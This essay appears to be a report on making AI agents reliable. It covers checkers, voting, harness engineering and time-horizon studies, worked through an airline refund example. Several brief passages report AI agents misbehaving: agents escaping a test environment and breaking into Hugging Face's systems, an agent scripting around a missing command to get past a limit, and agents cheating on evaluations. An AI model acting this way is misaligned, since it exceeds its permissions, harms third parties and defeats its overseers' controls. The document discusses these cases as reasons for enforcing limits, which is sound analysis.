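Many errors are impossible to rule out in advance but fairly easy to spot afterwards. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability p. A checker accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The share of all answers that are both right and accepted is pa, and the share that are wrong and accepted is (1 − p)b. Accuracy among accepted answers is therefore

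pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a model makes 1,000 refund decisions and gets 70% of them right, and a checker accepts 95% of the right decisions and 5% of the wrong ones. The checker accepts 665 of the 700 right decisions and 15 of the 300 wrong ones, so accuracy among accepted decisions is 665/680, or about 97.8%. If the checker instead accepts half of the wrong decisions, 150 of them get through and accuracy is only 665/815, or about 82%.

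The same result is easier to use as odds. The odds that an accepted answer is right are p/(1 − p) multiplied by a/b. The good checker multiplies the odds by 19 and the poor one by 1.9, while a checker that accepts everything leaves them unchanged. To reach 97.8% with the poor checker, the airline would need a model that is right about 96% of the time before checking. Improving the checker may well be cheaper than finding that model.

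The good checker also rejects 320 of the 1,000 decisions, and the model can try those again. If each attempt is independent of the last, accuracy among accepted answers stays at 97.8%, and only about 33 requests still have no accepted answer after three attempts.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a model that has misread a rule may misread it again. At the opposite extreme, the model is always right on 700 requests and always gives the same wrong answer on each of the other 300. If the checker is ordinary code, it returns the same verdict every time, so it accepts 15 of the wrong answers and the other 285 stay rejected until a person deals with them. But if the checker is a language model whose verdicts vary at random, each retry gives a wrong answer another 5% chance of acceptance. After three attempts, it has accepted about 43 wrong answers, and accuracy among accepted decisions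 has fallen to 94%. With unlimited retries, every wrong answer eventually passes and accuracy returns to 70%.

A designer can reduce this problem by limiting retries and by telling the agent why its answer failed, which makes the agent less likely to repeat the mistake. For example, the error messages from OpenAI's linters include instructions for fixing the code.

The formula also shows why environment design is easier in some fields than in others. Pan and colleagues point out that coding agents can compile a program and run its tests, but most of the agents they studied had no quick automatic signal of success. One team's insurance agent got feedback from delayed consequences, such as financial losses or late approvals for patients. Code can compare a refund amount with the fare in milliseconds, but it can't determine whether a bereavement claim is genuine. Checkers that look sound can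 also have a high b in practice.

### Splitting a task into small steps, with voting

Long tasks need error correction along the way, since one early mistake can ruin everything after it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested how far such correction can go. The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Earlier researchers had found that the leading reasoning models of the time usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

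Their system worked as follows:

1. A fresh model call handled each move. It saw the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model returned its next move and the resulting position, which became the input for the next call.
3. Software discarded any response that ran past 750 tokens or had the wrong format, without trying to repair it.
4. For each move, the software collected responses until one answer had three more votes than any other.

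The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small one without extended reasoning, and the system completed every move correctly. If a model gives the right answer with probability p and all its errors are the same wrong answer, the right answer wins by a margin of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of finishing the puzzle without an error:

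| Error rate of a single response | No voting | Margin of 2 | Margin of 3 | Margin of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 0 | about 0 | 34% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was on the order of one in 1,000 for short responses, so a margin of three was enough. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task twice as long costs little more than twice as much.

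Voting depends on splitting the task into small steps. If a model with a 1% error rate per move has to produce 1,000 moves in one response, it will get all of them right about once in 23,000 attempts, and two full responses will almost never agree. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves in each call. Splitting also keeps each prompt short, so earlier moves can't distract the model.

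Repeated errors threaten voting as much as they threaten retries. In a preliminary test, the researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. In the full run, however, a few steps were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Discarding long or badly formatted responses helped with the hard steps, reducing the number on which the first two votes were both wrong.

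The puzzle suits this method unusually well because its steps are easy to check. The system had no outside checker and relied entirely on agreement between responses. Under the given strategy, each position has exactly one correct next move, so software can count votes by looking for exact matches. The researchers also knew that move in advance, which let them measure the error rate on a sample, choose a model and a voting margin before paying for the full run, and confirm the result afterwards.

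Few business decisions have all these properties. Two good replies to a complaint rarely match word for word, so another model would have to judge whether they mean the same thing, and it could be wrong. Voting also favors whichever answer is most common. If a model misreads a fare rule in the same way 60% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer only 23% of the time.

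Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the Towers of Hanoi without a language model. They chose the puzzle to separate carrying out a known plan from the harder job of devising one, and they supplied the strategy themselves. They leave planning to future work, apart from promising early experiments on multiplying large numbers. The result is strong evidence that splitting and voting can cut error rates enormously when each step has a single answer, but it provides little evidence about tasks where the hard part is choosing the steps. In refund work, the steps best suited to this method are probably small reading tasks, such as finding the ticket number and travel date in a rambling email.

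The experiment is evidence against the assumption that a more capable model is always the better purchase. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors per step of the proprietary models compared, but GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest projected cost for the full puzzle, saving thousands of dollars.

### Declining a case or passing it to a person

One of Kirsh's strategies, "Just Say No", is to avoid the hardest cases, which improves an animal's average and worst results without making it more skilled. A beaver can look for another stream if the first is too difficult to dam, and a predator can wait for better weather before it hunts. Chess players do something similar when they choose opponents of their own standard.

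Suppose an airline receives 1,000 refund requests, of which 800 are routine and 200 are unusual. Its agent is right on 98% of the routine requests and 58% of the unusual ones, so it makes 100 errors and is right 90% of the time overall. If the airline passes every unusual request to its staff, the agent makes only 16 errors. If its filter catches only half of the unusual requests, the agent makes 58. The staff will also make some errors, and the airline has to pay them for the work. Because an agent that declines every case makes no errors, a comparison of two agents should include the share of cases each one declines.

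Hard cases are difficult to recognise beforehand. Kirsh accepts that no general method exists, but notes that particular tasks often provide cues and that a creature can remember what it failed at before. For an airline, the cues could include the amount of money involved, a missing document or a word such as "strike". Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have a second model score its confidence in each output. Experts receive the low-confidence outputs and a random sample of the high-confidence ones, which can reveal errors that the second model missed.

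Declining can also prevent learning, as Kirsh mentions in passing. If every strike claim goes to a person, the airline never finds out whether a new model could handle them. Unless it tests the model on old strike claims after each upgrade, it could keep the filter after it is no longer needed.

### Guides and sensors in software development

Software developers have gone furthest in combining these mechanisms. Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, sorts the controls around a coding agent in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026). Guides steer the agent before it acts, and sensors examine the result so that the agent can correct it. Either kind can be computational, which means that ordinary code does the work, or inferential, which means that a model does:

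| | Computational | Inferential |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | A tool that applies prepared changes to code | A file that explains the team's coding conventions |
| Sensor | Tests, type checks and linters | A code review by another model |

Computational sensors take milliseconds to seconds and give dependable results, so a team can run them on every change. Inferential sensors cost more and their results vary more, but they can be used to assess matters that no simple rule covers. Böckeler argues that a team needs both guides and sensors, because without guides an agent keeps making and correcting the same mistakes, and without sensors the team never learns whether its rules work.

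She expects people to improve these controls whenever a problem recurs. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, goes further and recommends a fix after any mistake, so that the agent never repeats it. That standard is realistic for a fix in code, such as a test or a missing permission. If the fix is another sentence of instructions, the agent may ignore it, and enough of them will recreate the oversized file that OpenAI's team had to abandon.

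Böckeler compared the available controls with a list of coding-agent failures she had compiled earlier. In her judgement, computational sensors reliably catch structural problems such as duplicate code and missing tests. Models catch some problems that require understanding meaning, such as needlessly complicated solutions. Neither reliably catches a misdiagnosed bug or a misunderstood instruction, and no sensor can establish that software is correct if nobody specified what it should do. She doesn't report measured detection rates, but her assessment of the limits carries some weight because she favours the approach. She adds that old, disorderly codebases need a harness most and are the hardest to build one for.

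OpenAI invested heavily in the agent's environment in its project. Lopopolo says progress was slow at first because the environment was underspecified, not because Codex lacked ability. When Codex failed, the engineers asked what tool, document or rule was missing and had Codex add it. They made the application easy for Codex to start and inspect, so that it could reproduce a bug, fix it and record videos of the application's behaviour before and after the fix. Codex reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents and revises the code until they approve it. People may review the result but don't have to, and Codex consults them when a decision needs human judgement.

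The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, produced about a million lines of code in five months. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long. But Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the code, including bad ones, so the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote their preferences down as rules and had agents check regularly for violations.

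This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and it has no comparison group. The engineers blame their early difficulties on the environment, but nobody tested whether a stronger model would have overcome them without the extra work. In *Harness Engineering - first thoughts*, Böckeler notes that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code. She also finds that the measures in the account protect the code's internal quality, but that it doesn't explain how the team verified that the product did what it should. Lopopolo himself cautions that the results depend on this codebase and may not carry over to others without a similar investment.

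The team lets agents merge changes with few blocking checks, on the grounds that mistakes are easy to correct and waiting slows the work. This is reasonable for an internal product whose engineers can reverse a change, but it would be dangerous where mistakes are harder to undo. An airline that pays a fraudster, for example, may not get the money back, so it has to run its checks before paying.

### How organisations constrain agents in production

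The broadest evidence on current practice comes from Pan and colleagues, who combined their 20 interviews with a survey of 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Eighty-six responses concerned systems in production or pilot use. Of these agents, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran fewer than five. Only 60 respondents answered that question, so the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points even if the sample were random. The sample was not random, because many participants came from the researchers' professional networks and events.

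The interviews also support investing in the deployment environment. Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows in which developers set the sequence of tasks. One agent, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each stage but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore without constraints, and it did so in an isolated environment with rigorous automated tests.

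Pan and colleagues conclude that practitioners achieve reliability by designing the whole system. Their data show that practitioners believe this and act on it, but not how much reliability the constraints add, because the researchers neither measured error rates nor compared constrained agents with freer ones doing the same work. Teams may also have set tight limits because 2025 models needed them, and newer models may justify longer runs.

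These teams combined environment design with capable models. Seventeen of the 20 used proprietary models, and engineers typically tried the most powerful ones available and kept whichever worked best. For many teams, the cost of running the model was negligible compared with the salaries of the experts it assisted. But upgrading to a newer model could break a working agent, because developers had fitted their prompts, harnesses and tests to the behaviour of a particular model. One team kept older models running alongside the new ones for that reason.

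## The case for investing in both

Many builders see no conflict in buying a strong model and then restricting what it can do, because they think the two investments serve different purposes. The model provides skill, such as working out what the sender of a rambling email wants. The environment provides information about what the organisation wants, who may authorise it and the facts of the case, along with the means to enforce limits.

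### Skill and authority

The investor Martin Casado wrote that he wavers between three beliefs about harnesses: that less harness is better, that developers who train a model and its harness together will win, and that harnesses have value of their own. Miessler replies that the first belief is right about instructions on how to work, and the third is right about information on what the user wants. He accepts that developers will train models to be better agents, but says they can't train in one customer's aims and constraints, which somebody has to supply from outside the model every time.

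It is harder to tell which instructions a better model would make redundant than Miessler suggests. "Confirm the customer's identity before discussing the booking" looks like an instruction about how to work, but the airline will need it however much the model improves, because that order protects customers' privacy. A useful test is whether the airline would still want the step if the model never made a mistake. It would keep the identity check but drop "think step by step".

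The case for investing in both is clearer when it comes to what agents are allowed to do. In *Agent harness engineering*, Vaykhansky and Shaket (2026) argue that capabilities are moving into models but that infrastructure must still enforce permissions and policy. They also claim that better models need stronger harnesses. A more skilful agent can find more ways around a weak limit. Their example is a July 2026 incident in which a leading laboratory's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

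Where a limit is enforced therefore matters, because an agent may write a script to get round a missing command, as Red Hat points out. Oracle notes that a harness may hold the configured rules, but that identity systems, tool servers and database permissions help enforce them. An airline can write its $500 refund limit into the harness, but the payment system should also reject any larger refund, whoever requests it. Red Hat and Oracle sell this kind of infrastructure, so they have an interest in the argument, but it is still sound. It also applies to people, since a firm doesn't give even a brilliant accountant unlimited power to sign cheques.

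If the instructions that supplement a model's skill go out of date at a different rate from the rules that set its authority, an organisation should build the two separately. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes an agent service whose interfaces stay the same while its harnesses change to keep up with better models. An airline could similarly keep its permissions and data connections separate from its prompting advice, so that it can delete the advice without changing the permissions.

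The roles of the model and the environment partly overlap. For example, a checker that catches misread fare rules reduces the same errors as a model that misreads fewer of them. Where they overlap, whether an organisation needs both depends on how many of these errors each one prevents.

### Substitutes and complements

Let R(m, e) be the reliability of model m in environment e, and let m′ be a stronger model and e′ a better environment. The interaction between the two investments is

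I = [R(m′, e′) − R(m, e′)] − [R(m′, e) − R(m, e)]

I is the gain from the stronger model in the better environment minus its gain in the old one. The investments are complements if I is positive and substitutes if it is negative. I also equals the gain from the better environment with the stronger model minus its gain with the weaker one, so each investment changes the other's gain by the same amount. If m and e can vary smoothly, the equivalent test is the sign of ∂²R/∂m∂e.

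Take the earlier checker, which accepts 95% of right refund decisions and 5% of wrong ones, and add it to two models:

| | Accuracy without checker | Accuracy with checker | Gain in points | Odds of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 70% | 97.8% | 27.8 | From 2.3 to 44 |
| Stronger model | 90% | 99.4% | 9.4 | From 9 to 171 |

The interaction, I, is about −18 percentage points, so the checker and the stronger model look like substitutes, because the stronger model leaves fewer errors for the checker to catch. But the checker multiplies both models' odds of a correct decision by 19, so I is zero in log odds, and the two investments are independent on that scale.

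Either percentage points or log odds can be an appropriate scale. Percentage points suit an airline that loses about the same amount on every wrong refund. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared models across harnesses, used log odds because a rise from 94% to 95% often reflects a larger gain in ability than a one-point rise near 50%.

An airline may also have a minimum standard and get no value from a system that falls short of it. The same four accuracy figures then support three different verdicts:

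| Accuracy required | What meets the standard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | The stronger model, the checker, or both | Substitutes |
| 95% | The checker with either model | The stronger model is unnecessary |
| 99% | Only the stronger model with the checker | Complements |

Two people could look at the same results and disagree about whether better models make checkers redundant, because one runs a film-recommendation service and the other approves payments. Anyone making a general claim should state the scale of use and the standard of reliability they have in mind.

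The example leaves out staff time. The checker rejects 320 of the weaker model's 1,000 decisions and 140 of the stronger model's, so the stronger model saves work even where the standard can be met without it. The example also assumes that the checker catches both models' errors equally well. Nori and colleagues warned that a better model's remaining errors may be harder to detect. If the checker accepted 10% of the stronger model's wrong decisions instead of 5%, accuracy would be 98.8%, and even the combination would miss the 99% standard.

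The history of agents is a rough example of how models and environments complement each other. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, recalls that AutoGPT and similar programs gave models full autonomy in the spring of 2023, when models made too many errors per step to finish long tasks. Claude Code gave a much better model similar freedom in 2025 and succeeded. McAteer concludes that a loop amplifies both a model's ability and its tendency to make errors. But harnesses had improved too, so this history can't separate the two causes. McAteer also quotes Lukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, who found it hard to pin down the cause of a sudden improvement in agents in late 2025 because the harness, the later stages of training and the underlying models had all changed.

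### Training a model with its harness

Some developers no longer treat the model and harness as separate products. OpenAI trains its Codex models with their harness present, as Gabriel Chua, an engineer there, confirms in a quote published by Willison (2026). Michael Bolin, also of OpenAI, says in Turing Post's *Quick answer* that his team makes sure training uses the product's own tools, so the model is familiar with them at release. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the coding company Cursor trained its Composer 2 model on tasks that imitate real Cursor sessions as closely as possible. The model learned to summarise its own progress when a job outgrew its context, which a harness might otherwise manage. McAteer expects models to continue taking over parts of the harness, and engineers to delete those parts.

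Training a model together with its harness can help because the harness determines what the model sees and which actions it can take. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) argues that training the same model through a different harness produces, for practical purposes, a different agent. Companies that use other developers' models have to adapt the harness to the model instead. Cursor, for example, adjusts its instructions and tools for each model it offers, since a model may favour patterns from its training.

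Gundlach and colleagues speculate that joint training could become a lasting advantage. Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to Claude, and few outsiders could afford to copy this. Claude and Claude Code performed exceptionally well together in their data, but the researchers say their analysis can't show that joint training was the reason. If they are right about joint training, a new Claude model could work worse than the old one in an airline's own harness. They also suspect that harnesses complement computing power, but don't have enough data to show it. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) sensibly recommends reporting a model's gains in the harnesses used for training separately from its gains in a harness it wasn't trained in.

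Experiments on small open models give a first idea of how large the joint gain can be. Qi, He and colleagues (2026), in *VACE*, improved the harness around Qwen3.5-9B, trained the model, or alternated between the two. They used questions about documents (OfficeQA) and simulated business workflows (AutomationBench), which award partial credit:

| What they improved | OfficeQA | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
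| Nothing | 32.1% | 50.3% |
| Harness only | 35.3% | 61.6% |
| Model only | 38.8% | 66.1% |
| Both | 45.3% | 75.2% |

Improving both the model and the environment raised scores on OfficeQA by 13.2 points, more than the 9.9-point total from improving each separately. On AutomationBench, the joint gain was 24.9 points, slightly less than the separate total of 27.2. The two investments looked like complements on OfficeQA and weak substitutes on AutomationBench. But OfficeQA had only 109 test questions, so the extra 3.3 points amount to fewer than four questions. It is safer to conclude only that improving both beat improving either alone.

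*JoMoHa* (Wu, Lan et al., 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it tests two saved versions of a model with the same harness on simulated household tasks. The harness raised the earlier model's success rate from 90.0% to 95.0% and the later model's from 91.5% to 96.5%. Both gained 5 percentage points, but the odds of success rose by a factor of 2.1 for the earlier model and 2.6 for the later one. An older version of the harness raised both models to 95.0%, so it helped the later model less than the earlier one on either scale.

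Combining the investments can also backfire. When Wu and colleagues alternated between long periods of training the model and training a second model to write its harness, success rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell over three further stages to 31.5%. Much of the drop came from the model itself, which did far worse even without the harness. But the harness had also become more harmful. In one task, the model had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. Because of a programming error, the harness failed to register that the sponge was already clean and kept telling the model to clean it again. An earlier version of the model had finished the task with the same faulty harness. The later version finished in 14 turns without the harness but ran out of its 50 turns with it. Training both on the outcome of each attempt, with extra measures to keep them compatible, raised success to 97.0%.

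*CoTrace* (2026) reports a milder reversal, from 90 to 85, after one excess round of training. Before adopting any harness change, Qi and colleagues tested it on the newly trained model, and 17 of the 44 proposed changes made results worse. An organisation that changes models would be wise to retest its harness in the same way.

Few organisations can do this kind of training themselves. *Co-Harness* (2026) describes another joint method, which requires a capable model to diagnose failures, a collection of failed runs and considerable computing power. People still have to do any structural redesign of the harness. Most buyers will get joint training only as part of a finished product.

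### Complementary changes in the organisation

Economists argue more broadly that the value of AI depends on changes throughout a business. In *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025) argue that language models look simple to use because the complexity has moved from the user to the organisation. At Morgan Stanley, an AI tool gives financial advisers a meeting summary, a draft email and updated client records about 40 seconds after they see a client, work that used to take half an hour. The tool relies on regulated data pipelines, procedures for managing the model's risks and specialists who oversee it.

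Hasan and colleagues predict that as general reasoning gets cheaper, routine writing will become less valuable, and good data, specialised tools, oversight and client relationships will become more valuable. For example, once a model can read thousands of refund claims a day, the airline benefits more from accurate booking records, and mistakes in them do more damage.

Their paper offers a conceptual framework and examples, and some of its figures come from the companies involved. It doesn't compare firms that reorganised with similar firms that only bought a model. It gives a good reason to expect complementary investment to matter, but doesn't estimate how much.

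### Choosing with a fixed budget

All this may be little help to a manager with $200,000 to spend. "Invest in both" doesn't say how much should go to each, and complements don't call for equal shares. The standard economic rule is to spend each dollar where it adds the most reliability. With smooth returns, the best split satisfies

(∂R/∂m) / cₘ = (∂R/∂e) / cₑ

where cₘ and cₑ are the costs of one more unit of model and environment. The rule works only if the manager can estimate the gains, and these vary greatly between tasks.

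Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WHALE*, show how much they vary. They used models with 2 or 4 billion parameters, and compared searching for a better harness, training the model, and alternating between the two in short phases:

| Task | Harness only | Model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by searching Wikipedia | 38.3% | 38.3% | 48.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 0.4% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
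| Chess puzzles | 19.8% | 22.2% | 29.8% |

On the Wikipedia questions, the original harness returned one short passage per search. A better harness raised the share of runs that found a document containing the answer from 27% to 61%. Harness search matched the accuracy of model training with about 6% as many trial runs. In mathematics, harness changes barely helped at first, because 96% of the model's responses rambled until they reached the length limit. Training reduced that share to 31%. Harness changes began to help after even a little training.

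The combined method received both the full training budget and the full search budget, so the table doesn't compare methods at equal total budgets. On the Wikipedia questions, though, the combined method reached its best result with 28% fewer trial runs than model training alone. Those counts exclude the use of Claude Opus 4.7 to write the candidate harnesses. Kim and colleagues also reported each method at the point where its test score was highest, which inflates all the results.

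Some researchers recommend a short harness search as a cheap diagnosis before extensive training. An airline can run a simpler test by collecting a few hundred past claims, including many that its agent got wrong, and running them through the current model and a stronger one, with and without the missing rules or a trial checker. The results estimate R(m, e) for each of the four combinations, and the airline can then compare the gains with the prices. This comparison should exclude limits on the agent's authority, because a more capable model can't replace them.

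Buying only one improvement may not be enough to meet a strict standard. If the airline in the worked example requires 99% accuracy and can afford either the checker or the stronger model but not both, it can't automate all its refunds. It might do better to automate fewer of them. If the weaker model is right on 98% of routine claims, the checker alone raises accuracy on those claims to 99.9%, and staff can continue to handle the rest.

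## Whether more capable models are more reliable

A stronger model usually makes fewer wrong decisions, as those calculations assumed, but an airline also needs to know whether the remaining mistakes become easier to predict and less costly. Zhou and colleagues gave a pessimistic answer in their 2024 *Nature* paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. Developers have released several generations of models since, so the paper is now mostly of historical interest.

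### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The most direct test is the one by Rabanser and colleagues. They scored 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, which came out in early 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant work such as web research, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that had survived an audit for errors. The procedure was:

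1. Each agent ran every task five times with the same instructions. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the model's output wherever the developer allowed it.
2. The agents then worked from five paraphrases of each task, which GPT-4o had written.
3. In further runs, the researchers injected tool and login faults with a probability of 20%, or changed the names and data formats that the tools used.
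4. After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence. On the airline tasks, a language model searched the record for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, and the separate properties moved at very different speeds:

| Property | Change in newer models |
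|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated runs | Little, and consistency is still low |
| Coping with tool faults and format changes | Little room for any, as most models already score near the maximum |
| Coping with rewording | Modest gains, with large differences between models |
| Calibration of stated confidence | Clear improvement |
| Telling successes from failures | Generally better on τ-bench, but no clear gain on GAIA, where some recent models are worse |
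| Following rules | Markedly fewer violations |

These results come from the version published at the 2026 ICML conference, which corrects a mistake in the calculation of outcome consistency in an earlier draft.

Better calibration helps an airline little if the agent's confidence still doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. The drop in violations is more valuable. But incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common violation for every model, and ordinary code that compares the amount with the fare could catch many of them.

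Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because a larger model can solve a task in several ways and doesn't always use the same one. The measure may also contribute, because it gives an agent that always fails the same score as one that always succeeds. An agent with a 10% or 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.64 for consistency, while one with a 50% chance scores 0. So a model's consistency score can fall as its success rate rises towards 50%, then recover as the rate rises further.

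Reliability rose more on τ-bench than on GAIA. One explanation Rabanser and colleagues offer is that τ-bench is more structured, which makes it easier for an agent to behave consistently. That would support the case for environment design, but it is only weak evidence because the two benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in many other ways.

The study has other limits. It used one harness per benchmark, and a different one might have changed the results. There were 26 airline tasks, so each one is worth nearly four points of accuracy. The model that judged rule violations may have made mistakes. Turning off randomness may have made agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

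A defender of scaling could accept all of this and still argue that the problem will disappear as models approach perfect accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues expect models to stay far from that point, partly because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. That reason is less convincing for a fixed job, such as handling an airline's refund claims. The claims mostly don't get harder, so a model may approach perfect accuracy on them while it struggles with the newest benchmarks.

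### Longer tasks at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best evidence that capability does bring reliability on tasks of a fixed length. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled people to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time. In simplified form, the curve is

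P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%. Both have risen enormously:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 min | 37 s |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 6 min | 57 s |
| o1 | December 2024 | 38 min | 6 min |
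| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 10 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | probably at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min |

For a job of fixed length, this is a large gain. The curves imply that success on a one-hour task rose from 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. An organisation that switched to the newer model and changed nothing else would have seen its failures on such tasks fall by more than half.

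The 80% horizon, however, comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon, so it is not a separate measure of reliability. If β stays the same, both rise by the same factor. Both describe average success, so they don't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. On the squared measure, its consistency on those tasks would be at least 0.67.

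Models can also rank differently on the two horizons. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% horizon is half that of Claude Opus 4.6, but its 80% horizon is longer. A buyer who needs dependable work on shorter tasks might therefore prefer Gemini, although the estimates are too noisy to settle the choice.

These measurements are noisy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the benchmark has few very long tasks, and that METR often had to estimate how long those would take a person. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and it does not treat its later estimate of about 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, as robust. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update, warned that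 capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Even the shorter horizons depend on how METR measures them. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that March, so the figures above for 2025 models may be somewhat too high. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

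Multiplying a model's time horizon by the same factor isn't always equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. The 80% horizon rose from 6 minutes for o1 to 32 minutes for GPT-5, and most of that rise was within the easier range.

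The rising horizons reflect better models and better harnesses together, so the trend doesn't isolate the model's contribution. METR chooses a harness for each model after trying it on a small set of tasks, and sometimes adjusts the harness to prevent spurious failures. It also reviews runs in which an agent may have cheated.

Few organisations would let an agent pay refunds at 80% accuracy. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. That estimate is too far from most of the data to plan around, but it suggests that a model can be impressive on long tasks and still be far from dependable on short ones.

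METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, since each one is self-contained and software can score it. OpenAI has published figures for its own research tasks, which are messier. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that between March and October 2026, the share that agents completed without human help rose as follows:

| Human time for the task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
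| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are OpenAI's own estimates of how well its agents work, but they support both sides. Unaided success at least doubled in seven months. Yet agents still needed help with most tasks of two to four hours, five months after METR put one model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. Results also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing software that serves models to users. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict, though four months is a short period. A company choosing when to automate a job should give more weight to results on that job than to either trend.

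### Random errors and repeated errors

An organisation can do more about some errors than others. Voting, for example, removes most random mistakes but confirms repeated ones.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how this mix changes as models get larger and tasks get harder. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They divide error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which changes between runs, and call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". Suppose an agent passes a test with probability p. Its average squared error is 1 − p, which splits into a bias term of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). The incoherent share is

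p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

In the earlier example, Agent B, which solves each task 80% of the time, has an incoherence of 0.8, while Agent A, which always fails the same two tasks, has an incoherence of 0.

Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually at least 30 times per question, on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficult questions take longer, which could explain part of this, but the pattern also appeared among attempts at the same question. When the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half, accuracy was similar, but the longer attempts were substantially more incoherent.

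Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every difficulty level. As size increased, their errors became more coherent on easy general-knowledge questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, although the researchers describe the second trend as noisy. The largest Qwen3 model had 32 billion parameters, and the Anthropic and OpenAI models date from 2025, so the result may not apply to current systems.

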